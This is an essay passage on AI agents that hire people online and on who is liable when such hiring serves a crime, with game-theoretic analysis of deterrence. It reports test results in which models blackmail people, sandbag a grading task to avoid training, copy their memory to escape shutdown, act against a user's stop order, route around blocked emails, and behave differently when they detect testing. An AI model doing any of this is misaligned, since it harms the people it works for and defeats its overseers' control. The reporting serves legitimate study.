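The police never identified El Money, but if a person was behind the name, a court could in principle have tried him. A court could not try an AI system that hired someone to commit a crime, even if investigators knew which system it was. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that current US law treats AI as property. It has no rights or duties, and nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime.

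### AI agents that hire people

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with little supervision, choosing its own steps and using tools such as a web browser or a payment account. Since February 2026 those tools have included RentAHuman, a marketplace that advertises that AI agents can hire people for real-world tasks. It lists more than 787,000 profiles and offers escrow, holding the payment until the worker has done the job. One agent used the site to ask for somebody to meet its user outside a Barcelona club at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi.

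Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 job postings publicly visible on the site on February 20. Of these, 99 came through channels meant for software rather than the web pages people use. This doesn't prove that an AI acted alone, because a person can write a script or approve each step. But one account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart, which suggests a good deal of automation.

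Some of the jobs looked fraudulent. Eight asked workers to create accounts in bulk, and one offered $60 an hour to pose as someone else in job interviews. Mehta and Deshkumar think people were behind the clearest frauds and used the software channels only to save effort. They found agents that seemed to act beyond their users' intentions only in milder cases, such as a coding assistant that subcontracted its work.

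Workers on the site can't tell who is hiring them. The platform labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used the software channels. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot as proof. The poster never accepted the application and never paid.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines what the law could do if an AI agent hired people to carry out a crime. Neither this paper nor Mehta and Deshkumar's reports a prosecution for this. The closest court case Krook discusses is that of Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II with a crossbow. A companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika told him his plan was wise. The chatbot encouraged the crime but didn't hire anybody or promise him anything.

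### Who answers for the crime

Krook focuses on three scenarios. In one, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to register the company and hold the meetings. The user intended no crime and the developer didn't foresee one. In another, the user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what he asked for. In the third, a user instructs a team of agents, which instruct other agents and hire people, and each branch has information only about its own part. Krook also considers a user who deliberately bypasses an agent's safeguards and a group of users who share one agent.

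| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent goes beyond a lawful instruction | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on what he knew |
| User deliberately has an agent commit a crime | Liable | Possibly, if negligent | Depends on what he knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | Out of reach | Unlikely | Depends on what he knew |
| Several users instruct one agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on what he knew |
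| Team of agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on what he knew |

Counting the AI system as a fourth party gives 20 outcomes. By Krook's count, the party in question is clearly liable in one, may be liable in ten and is not liable in nine. This overstates the liability gap, because five of the nine outcomes are for the AI system, which is never liable. A crime goes unpunished only if the other three parties escape liability too.

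The worker is the only party who could be held liable in every scenario. If the user is anonymous, the worker may also be the only person the police can find, and Krook expects this to give them a strong incentive to hold him responsible. Something similar happened after a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but not the company or its engineers.

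### A worker who knows nothing

The long-standing English doctrine of innocent agency treats a person who unknowingly carries out a crime as a kind of instrument and holds whoever arranged it responsible. In an old case that Krook retells, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife, who had unknowingly passed on the poison, was not. By the same reasoning, someone an AI agent pays to rent a van commits no crime if he doesn't know that a robber will drive it.

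He also gives the agent no hostage. This is a fairly direct inference from the theory, because compromising information has to be evidence of something punishable. If the agent told the police that he had rented the van, they would treat him as a witness rather than a suspect.

The worker might still worry that a court wouldn't believe him. With a penalty of 4, as in the earlier examples, that fear would outweigh a gain of 2 from cheating only if he put the chance of a wrongful conviction above 50%. He has more to fear if he suspected something and avoided asking. In the United States, prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge by showing willful blindness, meaning that the defendant deliberately avoided learning the facts.

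Ignorance also makes it easier for the worker to inform. A guilty recruit who reports his employer may go to prison, while an innocent one can show the police every message and lose only his fee. An employer who keeps workers innocent therefore has no hold over them and creates witnesses with little reason to stay silent, although each may know only one detail, such as the use of a van.

Krook would make workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, so that a court could punish them without proving a guilty mind. This would close part of the gap in liability and encourage people to ask what a job is for. But it could also give an unprosecutable employer a hostage it would otherwise lack, because a worker who learned too late what he had helped with would have committed an offense and would have a reason to hide it. Legislators could reduce this danger by exempting workers who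 report a crime as soon as they discover it.

### What the system has to lose

Now suppose the worker does know what he is doing, and the stranger who receives his film of a burning van is an AI agent. Gambetta and Przepiorka point out that guilty secrets are useless between people who are immune to punishment, and here only the agent is immune. The film can bind the worker, but he can't bind the agent in the same way because proof of its part in the crime can't send it to prison.

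Yet an agent that can't be prosecuted may still have something to lose. If the recruit reports it, the platform could freeze its account, and the developer could shut it down or retrain the model behind it. Whether these risks would restrain the agent is a matter of inference, and the numbers that follow are invented. They apply only to an agent that chooses its actions to advance some goal, such as having more money. An agent with no use for money would have no reason to keep the fee. But money can matter to an agent even if nobody intended it to. Krook cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency during training without being instructed to.

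Suppose the agent would lose 4 by being shut down and gains 2 by keeping the fee. If the recruit is certain to report it, the threat deters the agent only if a report would get it shut down more than half the time. If there is a 70% chance that he reports and a 70% chance that the report then works, the agent's expected loss is 1.96, slightly less than its gain. Even a certain loss of 4 would not deter an agent that could also extort 4 from him, since it would gain 6 in total.

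Copies could reduce the loss further. Krook argues that punishing a single running copy of an AI achieves little because a user can start another, while punishing the whole model penalizes copies that did nothing wrong. If there is an even chance that a copy survives the shutdown and carries on with the same goal and money, the expected loss is halved.

| Situation | Loss if the report works | Chance that it works | Expected loss | Does it outweigh a gain of 2? |
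|---|---|---|---|---|
| One traceable agent, no copies | 4 | 80% | 3.2 | Yes |
| A copy carries on half the time | 2 on average | 80% | 1.6 | No |
| Nobody can trace the agent | 4 | 20% | 0.8 | No |
| Indifferent to shutdown, but loses its account | 1.5 | 80% | 1.2 | No |
| Developer withdraws every copy of the model | 20 | 15% | 3 | Yes |

The last row shows that copies can also make an agent easier to deter. Human accomplices rarely share a single point of failure, but copies of a model usually depend on one developer, who may withdraw or retrain all of them after one serious report. This counts as a loss only if the agent's choices take the other copies into account. A developer cannot withdraw or retrain every copy of a model whose weights anyone can download.

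Some experiments suggest that models take such consequences into account. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the opposite label would be penalized, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time.

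In a separate simulation, an agent running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown. When its operator told it to wind up its work, it first copied its memory files to a public website. After the operator told it to remove them, it made a secret copy. These results are evidence that not every system is indifferent to shutdown or retraining. But Lynch and colleagues were deliberately searching for troubling behavior, and they didn't test whether the threat of a report would make a model keep a promise.

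An agent that the recruit can't identify is harder to threaten. In Mehta and Deshkumar's data, one account used three display names across its 20 postings, and a recruit who doesn't know that his employer is an AI can't know which developer to alert. The platform can track an account across display names because it gives each one an identifier that the poster can't choose, so the recruit might do better to complain to the platform than to the developer.

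It also matters whether anyone can find the operator, the person who started the agent. Krook cites the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that agents could become like satellites that people launch and then forget. If a known operator intended the crime, the recruit's messages could help convict him, and courts can order the preservation of chat logs. The operator then has far more to lose than the agent. This would make the agent's promises more reliable if the operator controls the payments, or if the agent avoids actions that would get the operator arrested.

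### Whether the system would inform

Like a handler abroad, an agent could send the film to the police anonymously and without fear of prison. But the police would question the recruit, who would have good reason to show them his messages. If the police traced the agent a quarter of the time, it would lose 1 on average by informing. Only an agent with many recruits would have a reason to accept that loss, because informing on one would frighten the rest. Such an agent would resemble the hub who holds everyone's secrets and commits no crimes himself, although a seized server could expose the whole group at once.

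An agent might also inform on a recruit who had kept his promises. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ran on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and had paid himself $35,000 from its funds. In some runs, it helped him hide the payment from investors. In one run, it helped him at first, then found stronger evidence and passed it to the lawyer handling the closure. Although the founder told it to stop, it later warned the investors while he was away.

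This behavior looks more like conscience than betrayal, but it gives an accomplice less reason to stay loyal, as resentment does in the venture game. Someone planning a fraud with such a model can't count on its silence just because it has cooperated so far.

The same researchers studied a model that needed a person to act for it. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant at a fictional version of Anthropic, found evidence that the company had exaggerated the safety of a new product. Managers told it to drop the matter, and the system blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question that she posted to researchers at other companies. It told her more than once that she was under no obligation, and it held nothing over her. Another AI played the employee, so the case can't show how a real person would have responded. But it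 suggests that a model might persuade people to act for it without needing a hostage.

### Deposits and legal standing

Escrow protects a worker better than a promise of payment does, but only against nonpayment. RentAHuman's escrow didn't help the researcher who followed the Instagram page, because the poster got what it wanted from the application alone. Of the 37 jobs marked as completed in Mehta and Deshkumar's data, 35 had no recorded worker, which suggests that other posters may also have got what they wanted from applications. Escrow would help an arsonist even less, because a lawful platform that understood the job would refuse it or call the police.

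In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design them to refuse illegal orders, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. They worry that officials could otherwise replace reluctant employees with "AI henchmen". If their proposal worked, an agent would refuse to take part in a crime, so it would not become a more trustworthy accomplice.

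As Krook describes it, a proposal by Yonathan Arbel, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein would have the law group a user's agents into an "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, tied to a human owner with a verified identity. The A-corp could make contracts and spend money, and courts could fine it into bankruptcy. This would give AI agents something like the advantage Schelling saw in a company's right to be sued.

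No court would make an A-corp pay an arsonist, just as none would divide Everet's loot. But the recruit could threaten the A-corp's money by reporting it. If it held 10 and a report had a 30% chance of costing it everything, its expected loss would be 3, enough to outweigh a gain of 2. An A-corp with only 1 could not lose more than 1, so lawmakers would have to require a minimum balance. The owner's verified identity might matter more than the money, since the owner can go to prison. Money and a verified owner would reassure criminal customers as well as lawful ones, though an agent that courts could fine would have more reason to avoid crime.

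Krook doubts that punishing AI systems can work. An agent that loses its identifier can start again under a new one, it has no body to imprison, and it feels no guilt. Krook considers the A-corp a partial answer but would rather place responsibility on users, developers and workers. Mukherjee and Chang also reject legal personhood for AI. They would have courts examine what a system was built to pursue, what it could predict and what safeguards it had as evidence about the people who designed and deployed it.

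Either approach would make it more likely that a report leads to a human who can be punished. Developers would still be hard to convict in the United States. As Just Security explains, a conviction for helping a crime generally requires intending the crime to succeed, and knowing that some customers misuse a product is usually not enough.

### Blackmail in simulated tests

The best-known evidence that AI systems will use compromising information comes from tests Anthropic published in 2025. In one, each model had access to a company's email and learned that an employee was about to decommission it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown. According to the report, models from every major provider Anthropic tested would do this kind of harm at least sometimes. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case outside a test.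 *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints part of the report.

A related real case followed in February 2026, when a volunteer maintainer of the programming library matplotlib rejected an AI agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him. He believed it was trying to shame him into accepting the code. The agent punished him without first making a threat, and it used public embarrassment rather than a secret.

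The model found Kyle's secret in his email; he had not given it as a hostage. The tests therefore resemble one-sided extortion more than an exchange between partners. The threat of a report could also hardly restrain the model. If the company was going to shut it down anyway, a report could add little to its losses, just as informing on a partner adds little when the police are about to discover a warehouse fire themselves.

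The scenario was also meant to give policymakers results vivid enough to make the risk feel real, according to a member of Anthropic's alignment team quoted in Willison (2026). Such a test can show that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

Later training greatly reduced the behavior in Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 initially misbehaved 22% of the time on average across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%.

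Training on a much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, worked at least as well and brought the rate to about zero. It also improved behavior on a broader audit, while training on imitations of the test did not. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The Next Web (2026) reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test.

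A model that scores zero on this test might still use a secret. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios designed to resemble the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. Sonnet 4.5 may also have recognized the test. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of knowing that it was being tested. In one of their own simulations, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file to help a user blackmail a fellow board member.

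None of these tests involved a person whom the model had hired for a crime, so applying the results to a recruit is an inference. The villain's paradox is a reason for caution, because a model that refuses to blackmail people will probably also refuse to commission an arson. Agents offering such work are therefore likely to be ones whose training failed or whose safeguards somebody removed, and a recruit would learn little about them from the good behavior of other models.
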